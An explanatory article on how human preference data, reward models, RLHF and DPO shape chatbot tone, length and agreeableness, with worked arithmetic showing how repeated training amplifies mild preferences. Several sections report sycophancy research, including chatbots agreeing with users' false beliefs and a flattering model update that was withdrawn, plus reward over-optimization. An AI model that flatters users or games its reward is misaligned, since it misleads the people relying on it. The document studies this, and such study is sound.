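# How crowd feedback changes an AI system's style and conduct, and the risks of the loop

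## The parts of the feedback loop and four meanings of "human-like"

Crowd feedback is many people's reactions to an AI system's replies, such as which of two answers they prefer, whether they press a thumbs-up button, and what they type next. Chatbot developers collect these reactions and use them to change how their systems write and how they treat users. This forms a loop, because people then judge the changed system's replies too.

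Whether human judgements make a system more human-like depends on what "human-like" means. The term has at least four meanings in this field, and a change that makes a system more human-like in one sense can make it less so in another.

### From a base model to an assistant

A chatbot is built on a large language model, a network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The numbers in the network that determine those probabilities are called weights, and training adjusts them. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the web. It continues text but doesn't reliably answer the user. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The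 model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an international convention on plant varieties and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a model that has gone through the later stages of training, gives only the name and the dates in office. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that the base model GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old by discussing gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if it were guessing the text of a random webpage.

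Post-training is everything that turns a base model into an assistant. In one of Lambert's examples, a user writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." A base model might continue with more posts from an imaginary forum. Lambert describes two replies an assistant could give, which offer nearly the same advice. The blunt one tells the user that they will be fine, recommends practice and sleep, and tells them to stop overthinking it. The warm one first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then suggests doing one practice run, choosing one or two main points, and resting.

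Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model further on those answers, still by next-word prediction. If someone writes a reply to the panicking presenter, training makes each word of that reply more probable, given the prompt and the words before it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this stage used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern for later assistants. The resulting model answers prompts, but imitation doesn't teach it which of two decent answers people like better.

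Preference pairs supply that information. The model produces both the blunt and the warm reply, an annotator picks the warm one, and the developer stores the prompt, the two replies and the choice. Lambert points out in the chapter *Preference Data* that people find it far easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one, and that the chosen answer need not be right, only preferred to the alternative. Ouyang and colleagues sped up the work by asking annotators to rank between four and nine replies at once, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs for each prompt. Their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a good share of the choices would have been reversed if a different annotator had made them.

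Nobody can read every reply that a model produces during training, so the developer trains a reward model, which scores a reply to a prompt with one number. The reward model learns to score the reply an annotator chose above the one they rejected, and the gap between the two scores represents how likely a person is to prefer the first. After many pairs like the one about the presentation, it will tend to score warm replies above blunt ones even for prompts that no annotator saw, such as a message from somebody who dreads a dental appointment. The reward model imitates human judgement only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by annotators whose data they had been trained on, and about 70% of those made by other annotators.

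Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then uses the reward model to train the assistant. The assistant generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring kinds of reply more probable. If sympathetic openings score well, more replies will open sympathetically. No person looks at the replies in this stage; InstructGPT's used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the assistant's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. Without such a penalty, training can keep raising the score long after the score has stopped tracking what people want, a failure known as over-optimization.

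*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model. Given the presentation pair, DPO raises the probability of the warm reply and lowers that of the blunt one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. It makes the largest adjustments when the model ranks the two replies in the wrong order. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert shows how one Tülu 3 model answers the question of what RLHF is at two stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, it answers in four paragraphs of plain prose. After DPO, its answer contains similar information but is longer, with numbered points and bold headings.

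Preference training is one part of post-training. Developers also run reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and choose the examples for supervised fine-tuning. A difference between a finished assistant and its base model is therefore weak evidence about the effect of crowd feedback, unless someone has compared the model stage by stage.

### Three kinds of crowd

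OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge replies for InstructGPT. It chose them by a screening test and gave them written instructions and a chat room for questions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledges that the model followed the preferences of these contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, with some influence from customers, who had written most of the prompts. A contractor comparing two replies to the panicking presenter would therefore be guessing what a stranger needed, and Ouyang and colleagues note that the guess could be wrong.

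Volunteer voters judge replies to their own questions. The best-known venue is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. The site doesn't select voters for their judgement or give them rules for choosing between answers.

Ordinary users are by far the largest potential crowd, and many of them give feedback without meaning to. Some of their signals are deliberate, such as a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers that ChatGPT displays side by side. Others come from what users do next. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages were renewed attempts that contained some feedback on the previous answer,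 while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. The researchers turned the renewed attempts into preference pairs. If the presenter answers the blunt reply with "that's not helping, I'm really scared", a model rewrites the reply to address the complaint, and the rewritten version is recorded as the preferred one, even though the user never compared two replies.

### Three routes from feedback to behaviour

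Developers finish training a chatbot's model before serving it to users, so its weights do not normally change during a conversation. If the presenter asks for a gentler tone, the next reply may be gentler because the text from which the model computes it now includes the request. A thumbs-down has even less immediate effect. It goes into a database, and Lambert observes that companies differ in whether they train future models on such data or use it only to compare models.

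Retraining is the slow route, described in the pipeline above. It changes the weights, so it can change replies to people who never gave feedback.

Changing the text that the model reads takes effect immediately. This text includes the conversation so far, any standing instructions from the developer, and any notes about the user that the product has saved. Jin and colleagues retrained their model and also gave it a written summary of each user's tastes when it replied. A few paragraphs can have a large effect. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time and then say which was the human. With a bare instruction to pass as a person, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human in 36% of its games. With added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses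 slang, the figure rose to 73% without any retraining.

The remaining route runs through the developer's judgement. Complaints, surveys or a poor place on a leaderboard may persuade a company to rewrite the standing instructions, order new training data or bring back an older version. People decide here, and they can decide against the scores. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released a version with better results in mathematics, coding and reasoning over candidates that did best on chat benchmarks. (The judges in those benchmarks were themselves language models, standing in for human raters.)

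### Four senses of "human-like"

Human-like tone is wording that sounds as if a particular person said it. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) uses the small language model GPT-2 to measure how much more probable a text is after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". "Hello!" scores above zero, and a string of computer code scores below zero. When asked for the capital of Malawi, an assistant with little human-like tone says that the capital is Lilongwe, while one with a lot says that it is happy to help and is pretty sure the answer is Lilongwe.

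Resemblance to human writing concerns grammar, vocabulary and variety. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, define it separately for each type of text, such as news, fiction or conversation. They count 67 linguistic features in collections of human and machine texts of the same type, and test whether the two collections differ more than two samples of human writing would. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares the variety of words and sentence structures in human and machine news writing. A dry news report can resemble human writing very closely and have almost no human-like tone.

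Behavioural similarity is how closely a model's choices and errors match those of people doing the same task. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tests for it with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychological experiments with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. For example, if people in a gambling experiment stay with an option for several rounds after it stops paying, a model that switches at once plays better than they do but is less similar to them.

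Passing as human means that someone conversing with the system judges it to be a person, as in the games that Jones and Bergen ran. Mistakes can help a system pass. One of their participants picked a witness as the human because it had made an error.

The warm reply to the presenter may be human-like in one sense but not in another. Its tone is human-like because it sounds like a considerate friend. It might do badly in a Turing test, because few strangers answer a panicked message with an orderly plan, and "ugh same, mine's at 9" would be more convincing. A single reply can't establish whether the model's writing resembles human writing as Nieth and colleagues define it, because their definition compares whole collections. If a model opened every answer to an anxious user by remarking how stressful that sounds, each answer might pass for a friend's, but a thousand of them would vary far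 less than answers from a thousand friends. We also can't infer from any of this what the model would choose in a gambling experiment.

### History

Researchers had trained systems on human ratings and rankings for years before applying the method to language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made it practical for large neural networks. People watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the system. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. OpenAI brought the method to a general-purpose language product with InstructGPT in 2022. Annotators preferred replies from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3,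 which had 175 billion. ChatGPT made RLHF widely known soon afterwards.

### The loop

The 2017 experiments also showed why people need to keep judging a system's behaviour as it changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of what people wanted, and nobody was judging the new behaviour. Language model developers keep collecting preferences for a similar reason. Lambert describes it as standard practice to collect them on replies from the current family of models, because each model has its own tendencies, and the makers of Llama 2 gathered theirs in 14 stages. For InstructGPT, most comparisons came from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, though Ouyang and colleagues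 note that the cycle of comparison and training can continue indefinitely.

The model replies to the presenter, sometimes bluntly and sometimes warmly. People favour the warm replies, training makes those more common, and the new model answers the next anxious user. By then blunt replies may be so rare that people are choosing between a warm reply and a warmer one. Earlier choices have already narrowed the range of replies they see, and their own choices go into the next round of training.

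## Which styles people reward when they compare replies

People who compare two replies usually record which one they prefer but not why. The replies may differ in accuracy, length, layout and tone, so researchers have to work out afterwards which of these affected the choice. People tend to reward fuller answers, familiar wording and agreement. Researchers haven't found a general preference for assistants that sound human, and in the largest study of tone, people slightly preferred replies that sounded less like a person.

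### Human-like tone

That study is the one in which Cheng and colleagues introduced HumT, their score for human-like tone. For a text *s*, the score is

HumT(*s*) = log [ (P("He said *s*") + P("She said *s*")) / P("It said *s*") ]

where P is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the words. "Hello!" scores above zero because in GPT-2's training text people say hello far more often than things do. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters of a text, so for a long reply it mostly reflects the opening. Four students labelled samples of text by hand as a check, and the texts they thought more human-like had higher scores on average.

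Cheng and colleagues then scored more than 400,000 examples from five collections of preferences. Two of them, Chatbot Arena votes and PRISM (1,500 participants from 75 countries), came from people using chatbots. Developers use the other three, Stanford Human Preferences, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, for preference training. UltraFeedback is weaker evidence about people because a language model supplied its ratings. In all five, the preferred replies had a less human-like tone on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, where the mean scores were 0.04 for preferred replies and 0.08 for rejected ones. These scores are logarithms, so the preferred replies were about 4% less human-like.

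This difference is small, and tone may not account for all of it. In one pair from Chatbot Arena, a user asks how to make a piece of code asynchronous. One model answers "No problem, I can help you with that!" and the other lists ways to do it. In another pair, a user asks how old the system is, and one model answers that it is 30 while the other explains that it is an AI. In both pairs, the more human-sounding reply is also less useful or less honest, so a voter with no opinion about tone would probably have rejected it anyway.

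The preference varied with the subject. When PRISM participants exchanged greetings, the replies they preferred were 3% more human-like than those they rejected, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. The Arena data showed no significant difference for mathematics questions. Requests for life advice drew more human-like replies overall, but Arena voters still tended to choose the less human-like of the two. Someone who picks the warm reply to the panicking presenter is therefore going against the average, although Cheng and colleagues cite other research in which people who wanted emotional support favoured empathetic language.

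Dating is a plausible exception. Dubé (2026), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, asked 307 people to rate ten answers from a possible partner's dating profile, labelled either human or AI. A language model had written all of them. The label made no significant difference to how interested or close participants felt, but the quality of the answers and how human they seemed did.

Cheng and colleagues also adapted their method to measure other impressions. For social closeness, they compared the probability of a text after phrases such as "My friend said" with its probability after "The stranger said". Human-like tone correlated positively with closeness (0.87), warmth (0.45) and femininity (0.47), and negatively with social status (−0.80). The replies people preferred were accordingly more distant, less warm, less feminine and higher in status. These correlations may be partly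 due to using GPT-2 and similar phrases for every score. They still matter for the risks of the loop, because earlier research links closeness and warmth in chatbots to emotional dependence and too much trust.

### Training a model to sound less human

The same researchers used their HumT score to build DumT, a method for making a model sound less human. They trained a small Llama 3 model with DPO on 500 preference pairs in which the preferred reply also had the lower HumT score, and trained a second copy on 500 pairs picked at random. DumT lowered the score most, but the random pairs lowered it too, which suggests that ordinary preference data can make a model sound less human without anyone intending it.

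The researchers then showed 492 people in the United States replies from the DumT model and the original. Raters preferred DumT for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Raters who preferred the original called it friendly, personable and engaging, while others found it "too friendly". Those who preferred DumT said it was less wordy and gave more detail, and some objected to an AI pretending to have feelings. One disliked the implication that the system was sorry.

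When the researchers simply instructed a model to sound less human, it produced awkward text that people disliked and described as robotic, so these raters didn't want coldness for its own sake. The DumT model also scored higher overall than the original, 0.70 against 0.65, on RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks the better of two answers higher. That gain is hard to interpret because in one set of mathematics problems in the test, 94% of the wrong answers contained the word "I" and almost none of the right ones did, so a model could do well there by avoiding the word. On a set of easy chat comparisons, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.12.

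Cheng and colleagues found that chatbot replies score higher on human-like tone than ordinary web text, and they attribute this to post-training. That is odd if preference data push against such a tone. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning or the conversational setting itself could be responsible, but their comparison doesn't separate the stages.

### Length, formatting and confidence

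Length is the best-known influence on votes. Lambert suggests that longer answers seem more thorough, helpful or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. The effect is strong enough that the makers of two automatic benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added corrections for length so that models couldn't win by being wordy. A longer answer may also be a better one. Starling Beta rose ten places on Arena after preference training, and although its replies had grown longer, Lambert thinks the extra length helped readers. The Llama 3 models, however, did very well on Arena with shorter, wittier replies than their rivals.

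Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, tried to hold content roughly constant by keeping only pairs of replies with similar meanings. They measured nine features of style in each reply and estimated how each feature changed the odds of winning. In two collections of Arena votes, the odds were 89% and 68% higher for each step up in how rich a reply was in information. Friendliness improved the odds by 29% in one and had no significant effect in the other, even though both came from the same site. In a third collection, MultiPref, clearer presentation, more complex vocabulary and more persuasive language all improved the odds.

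The evidence on confidence is mixed. In MultiPref, an authoritative tone slightly reduced a reply's chances of being preferred, by 11%. But Chevi and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred inaccurate answers that sounded certain or authoritative, or that didn't admit their limits. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave annotators machine-written answers with deliberate flaws and found that they were more forgiving of factual errors than of answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Short or ungrammatical answers are easy to spot, but a rater has to know or look up the facts to notice that a fluent answer is wrong.

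### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, so if voters prefer long answers, a wordy model can look more capable than it is. In August 2024 the site's researchers introduced a correction called style control. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when users' experience suggested otherwise.

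The ordinary Arena ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds a term for the difference in style:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + *w* × (style of A − style of B)

Here "style" means the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, each with its own weight *w*. A regression finds the model strengths and style weights that best fit all the votes. It can estimate how much length helps, whichever model wrote the answer, because the same model sometimes gives the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

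Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which is a log-odds of about 0.41. If A usually writes longer answers, and the regression estimates that the extra length adds 0.30 to A's log-odds, the remaining 0.11 is the difference in strength. With answers of equal length and similar formatting, we'd expect A to win about 53% of the time.

In the real votes, length mattered much more than formatting. GPT-4o-mini fell in the corrected ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later noticed that newer models on the site were more expressive, so they added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*.

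The correction can't fully separate style from content. If a model writes more because it has more to explain, the regression may attribute to length some of the votes that the explanation earned, and so underrate the model. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with emotional tone, because positive answers may also tend to be better and votes alone can't show which quality people were rewarding. Separating the two would require an experiment that varies the tone of the same answer.

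Developers can tailor a model to these voters, as Meta did with Llama 4. In April 2025 Meta announced that an experimental chat version of its Llama 4 Maverick model had taken second place on Arena. Users soon noticed that this version wrote long, excitable answers full of emoji, unlike the version Meta had released to the public. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of that model's contests and added the public version to the site, where it ranked around 32nd.

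The experimental version still ranked fifth with style control, which corrects for length and formatting, so the correction removed only a small part of its lead over the public version. The rest of the lead may have come from a chatty manner that the correction didn't measure, or from other differences between the two models. The experimental version's high rank on Arena was a poor guide to the model people could download.

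### Familiar wording

People may also favour a reply because its wording is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They link it to well-known findings in psychology: people come to like things they have met often, and they tend to take text that is easy to read as truer and better. The researchers express the idea as an equation:

reward = true usefulness + α × log-probability of the reply + noise

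The log-probability comes from a base model and is higher for more common wordings. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful replies gets the higher reward.

One test of whether people prefer more typical replies used HelpSteer, a collection in which people rated each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. The estimate of α, the weight raters gave to typicality, was 0.57 ± 0.07 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

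However, two equally correct replies can still differ in usefulness. A typical reply may also be clearer or better organised, and a rater who rewards it for that is not showing a bias. The estimate of α probably reflects both a taste for the familiar and some real advantages of conventional prose.

The bias toward familiar answers matters most where many answers would do equally well. Hundreds of jokes would suit someone who asks for one about coffee, and a slight preference for familiar jokes can decide which one the model tells each time. Training can amplify that preference until the model tells the same few jokes, though *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models have too much variety. The bias could make each reply more like human writing, by favoring wording that is common in human text, but make the replies as a group less like it,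 because they would lack the oddities that distinguish one person's writing from another's.

### Differences between raters

The averages hide a good deal of disagreement, as the near-even split over DumT shows. In the PRISM data, Cheng and colleagues found that neither race, gender, age nor familiarity with language models explained which participants liked a human-like tone.

Personality might explain some differences in taste. In a second study, Chevi and colleagues had ten daily chatbot users fill in a personality questionnaire and adjust sliders until the style of a reply suited them. More extraverted users preferred plainer and less friendly replies. Users who scored high on neuroticism liked figurative language and disliked an authoritative tone, while those who scored high on openness liked both. Ten people, all in their twenties and from the United Kingdom, are far too few to establish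 any of this, and only 162 of their choices were usable. The study is better evidence that tastes differ than of how they relate to personality.

Such differences tend to disappear in training. Lambert notes that developers train models to match the average preference of many annotators. If six people in ten like a long answer and four like a short one, a reward model that doesn't distinguish between the two groups will score long answers higher for all ten. The choice of whose votes count therefore affects who gets an assistant that suits them.

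### Whether people want what they choose

Developers who train AI systems on people's preferences usually assume that people choose the replies they want. Replies that agree with the user are a good test of that assumption, because people can enjoy agreement and still have reasons to want something else.

Braeden Hall and William Hart published such a test in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of the 438 participants picked a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

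People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. But those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more thoughtful messages. The standard chatbot had similar effects to the validating one. Lee connects this to training on human approval, which contributed to a flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

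A company that measured enjoyment or return visits would therefore have picked the validating chatbot, while one that asked people what they had learned would have picked the challenging one. This shows that what people choose can differ from what they want. It doesn't show that the participants would have been better off with the challenging chatbot. As Lee points out, the experiment covered one conversation on one kind of problem, and it measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether they made better decisions. Someone having a terrible day may want comfort, and the panicking presenter probably does too.

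The psychology news site PsyPost reports on three experiments in which people discussed political issues with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. To separate the effect of validation from that of facts, the last experiment, with 1,183 participants, had some chatbots give information about the issue and others only agree or disagree. People's enjoyment came mainly from the validation. They also tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased.

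Myra Cheng, who led the HumT study, found something similar when she and her colleagues had people discuss real disputes with an agreeable or a less agreeable AI (Cheng et al., 2026). The agreeable one left people more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship and more eager to keep using the model. According to Stanford University (2026), participants rated both kinds of AI as objective equally often. If people can't tell that a chatbot is taking their side, they aren't knowingly choosing flattery over candour when they prefer it, and some may believe its answers are more accurate.

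Economists at Bocconi, Stanford and Sciences Po designed a trial that could separate these explanations. In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered for May 2026, participants answer multiple-choice questions, see an AI's response to most of them, say how likely the AI is to be right and rate the response out of five stars. The researchers vary when participants learn the correct answers. If participants who know the AI is wrong still rate it highly when it agrees with them, they like agreement for its own sake. If the ratings drop, participants had mistaken agreement for accuracy, and a developer who trained on the earlier ratings would give them something they didn't want.

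## How judgements become changed behaviour

Most preferences researchers have measured are mild, with people favouring one style in perhaps six comparisons out of ten. Preference training can still turn a mild preference into something a model does almost every time. An assistant that writes casually in 20% of its replies and formally in the rest illustrates how.

### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, the formula Arena uses to rank chatbots, applied here to single replies. Each reply *y* to a given prompt has a reward *r*(*y*), which can be any number. The probability that a person prefers reply *A* to reply *B* depends on the gap between their rewards:

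P(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))))

Here exp(*t*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *t*. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.405 between the rewards gives 60%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. For example, a reply that wins 60% of the time has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the gaps and the probabilities unchanged.

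The developer fits the reward model by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all recorded choices. Suppose casual replies win 60 of 100 comparisons with formal replies that are otherwise equally good. The average is smallest when the casual replies' reward is 0.405 higher. If it were 1 higher, the model would predict that casual replies win 73% of the time, and the 40 losses would raise the average by more than the 60 wins lowered it.

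The reward model's estimate of how strong a preference is therefore depends on how often people choose a reply. Annotators often rate the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers have commonly kept only which reply won. A 60% win rate could come from people who barely care or from two groups with strong, opposing preferences.

### The penalty for moving away

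The next step uses the rewards to change the model. Write π₀(*y*) for the probability that the starting model gives reply *y* to the prompt, and π(*y*) for the probability under a new model. RLHF looks for the π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average reward of the new model's replies − β × KL(π, π₀)

The KL term measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. It is the average, over the new model's replies, of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), and it equals zero when the two models are identical. β sets how strongly training penalises this movement, so a large β keeps the new model close to the old one.

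If a casual tone earns 0.405 more reward and everything else is equal, raising its share from 20% to 94% adds about 0.30 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 1.28. The penalty is β times that divergence, so it outweighs the gain when β is 1 but is only 0.13, less than the gain, when β is 0.1.

The best possible new model, π₁, has a simple form:

π₁(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

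Training multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by *Z*, the sum of all these products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other model does better, take logarithms and rearrange:

*r*(*y*) = β log(π₁(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*

If we substitute this expression for the reward, the quantity that RLHF maximizes becomes β log *Z* − β × KL(π, π₁). The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π₁, so π₁ maximizes the quantity.

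Real training only approaches this ideal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula and list what it leaves out: developers have a limited number of comparisons, and the network's capacity and the computing budget restrict how closely the trained model can match π₁.

### How DPO reaches the same target

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced as a way to train on preference pairs directly, starts from the rearranged equation above. It expresses the reward of a reply through the probabilities that the old and new models give it, plus the term β log *Z*. That last term is the same for every reply to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so the term cancels:

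P(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log[π(*A*)/π₀(*A*)] − log[π(*B*)/π₀(*B*)])))

The developer can now fit π to the recorded choices as it would fit a reward model, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected). For the casual tone, the fit is best when β times the difference between the two logarithms equals 0.405. Training has then multiplied the odds of a casual reply over a formal one by exp(0.405/β), the same factor that the RLHF formula gives.

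The two methods agree in the ideal case, where the pairs cover all the relevant replies. In practice, DPO learns from a fixed collection of pairs that may not cover them. The formula constrains only the gap between the two replies in a pair, so training can lower the probability of both, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to replies that nobody compared.

### From 20% to 94%

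Training favours every casual reply over a formal one by the same factor, so it multiplies the odds of a casual reply by 1.5^(1/β). The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. One round with β = 1 raises them to 0.375, so 27% of replies are then casual.

Developers rarely stop after one round of training. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes post-training as many rounds in which the latest model writes new replies, a reward model or another language model scores them, and DPO or a similar method trains on the scored replies. If each round starts from the previous round's model and raters' preferences stay the same, the factor of 1.5 applies in every round.

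| Rounds at β = 1 | Single round with the same effect | Odds of a casual reply | Share of casual replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | β = 1 | 0.375 | 27% |
| 2 | β = 0.5 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 5 | β = 0.2 | 1.90 | 65% |
| 10 | β = 0.1 | 14.4 | 94% |

Ten cautious rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty, because each round's penalty counts only the distance from the previous model and nothing limits the total. If every round measured the distance from the original model, the share would stay at 27% however often the developer repeated the training. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 as their default, so it isn't an extreme setting. However, practical training usually stops before it reaches the ideal solution.

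A slight majority preference can therefore become something the model does almost every time. People still prefer the formal reply in 40% of comparisons, but the final model writes one only 6% of the time. Training keeps moving the model toward the style with the higher reward, and the penalty only limits how far it moves. If training instead matched how often people choose each style, 40% of replies would be formal.

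The example assumes that raters never tire of the casual tone. If they do, its win rate falls, and the share stops growing once the win rate reaches 50%. This correction only happens if the company collects new comparisons. If it reuses old ones, it will keep training the model to match a preference that people no longer have.

The same arithmetic means that a reply with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward, so selection can't amplify a trait that is absent from the starting model. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a very rare trait takes a long time to spread. With the same 60% win rate and β = 1, a trait that starts in 1 in 1,000 replies reaches about 5% of replies after ten rounds and 77% after twenty. In practice, such a trait may never appear among the replies that people judge. Supervised fine-tuning matters here because its example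 answers can make a rare or absent trait common enough for preferences to act on.

### Which traits grow

Real replies differ in many ways at once, and raters don't reward traits one by one. Shapira and colleagues found a general condition for when a trait becomes more common. Let *g*(*y*) be 1 if a reply has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w*(*y*) = exp(*r*(*y*)/β) be the factor from the formula for π₁. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.) Then

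change in the trait's share = Cov(*g*, *w*) / *Z*

The covariance, Cov, is the average of *g* × *w* minus the product of the separate averages of *g* and *w*, all taken over the starting model's replies. It is positive if replies with the trait tend to have higher factors. For the casual tone at β = 1, *w* is 1.5 for casual replies and 1 for formal ones, so the average of *w*, which is also *Z*, is 1.1. The average of *g* × *w* is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30, and the product of the averages is 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22. The covariance is therefore 0.08, and dividing it by 1.1 gives 0.073, the same rise from 20% to 27%.

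A trait becomes more common when replies the model already gives tend to earn higher reward if they have it, even if nobody likes the trait itself. If casual replies also happen to be clearer, and people reward only the clarity, the casual tone spreads too. This may be why even randomly chosen preference pairs made a model sound less human in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Lambert mentions another bias that training can pick up, in which the beginning of a reply disproportionately influences which reply people prefer. A habit confined to the first sentence could spread because of this bias.

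The change is also proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the starting model's replies that show the trait. Other things being equal, it is therefore largest when half the replies show it. Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. If the starting model almost always corrects a certain mistake, training has few agreeing replies to amplify.

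Whether agreement has the higher average reward depends only on comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. It does if the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing reply, averaged over all such pairs, are positive. This average can differ from the majority verdict. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, because the reply is absurd. The log-odds are 0.405 in each of the nine and −4.6 in the tenth, for an average of about −0.1, so agreement has the lower average reward even though raters leaned toward it in most pairs.

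Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to choose the reply that shares it. Lambert credits a similar question to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The conjecture is untested, but if it is right, it would matter a great deal who judges the replies. Arena voters and ordinary users nearly always judge replies to their own prompts, while a company can hire contractors to judge replies to other people's.

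### Best-of-N selection

A developer can also use a reward model without training anything. In best-of-N selection, the model writes *N* replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues proved a matching result:

change in the trait's share = *N* × Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N*−1))

A reply's reward rank, *U*(*y*), is the share of the model's replies that score no higher than it does. When *N* is large, *U*^(*N*−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring replies, so the traits that become more common are the ones those replies tend to share.

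Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring reply, however small its lead. If casual replies always score slightly above formal ones, a casual reply wins whenever there is at least one among the *N*. If each reply has a 20% chance of being casual, the probability of this is 1 − 0.8^*N*, which is 59% for four replies and 89% for ten. The reward model can favour casual replies in every comparison, even if that taste decided only 60% of the human comparisons.

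To test their theory, the researchers took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers applied best-of-N, agreement became more common on those prompts as *N* increased and less common on the rest.

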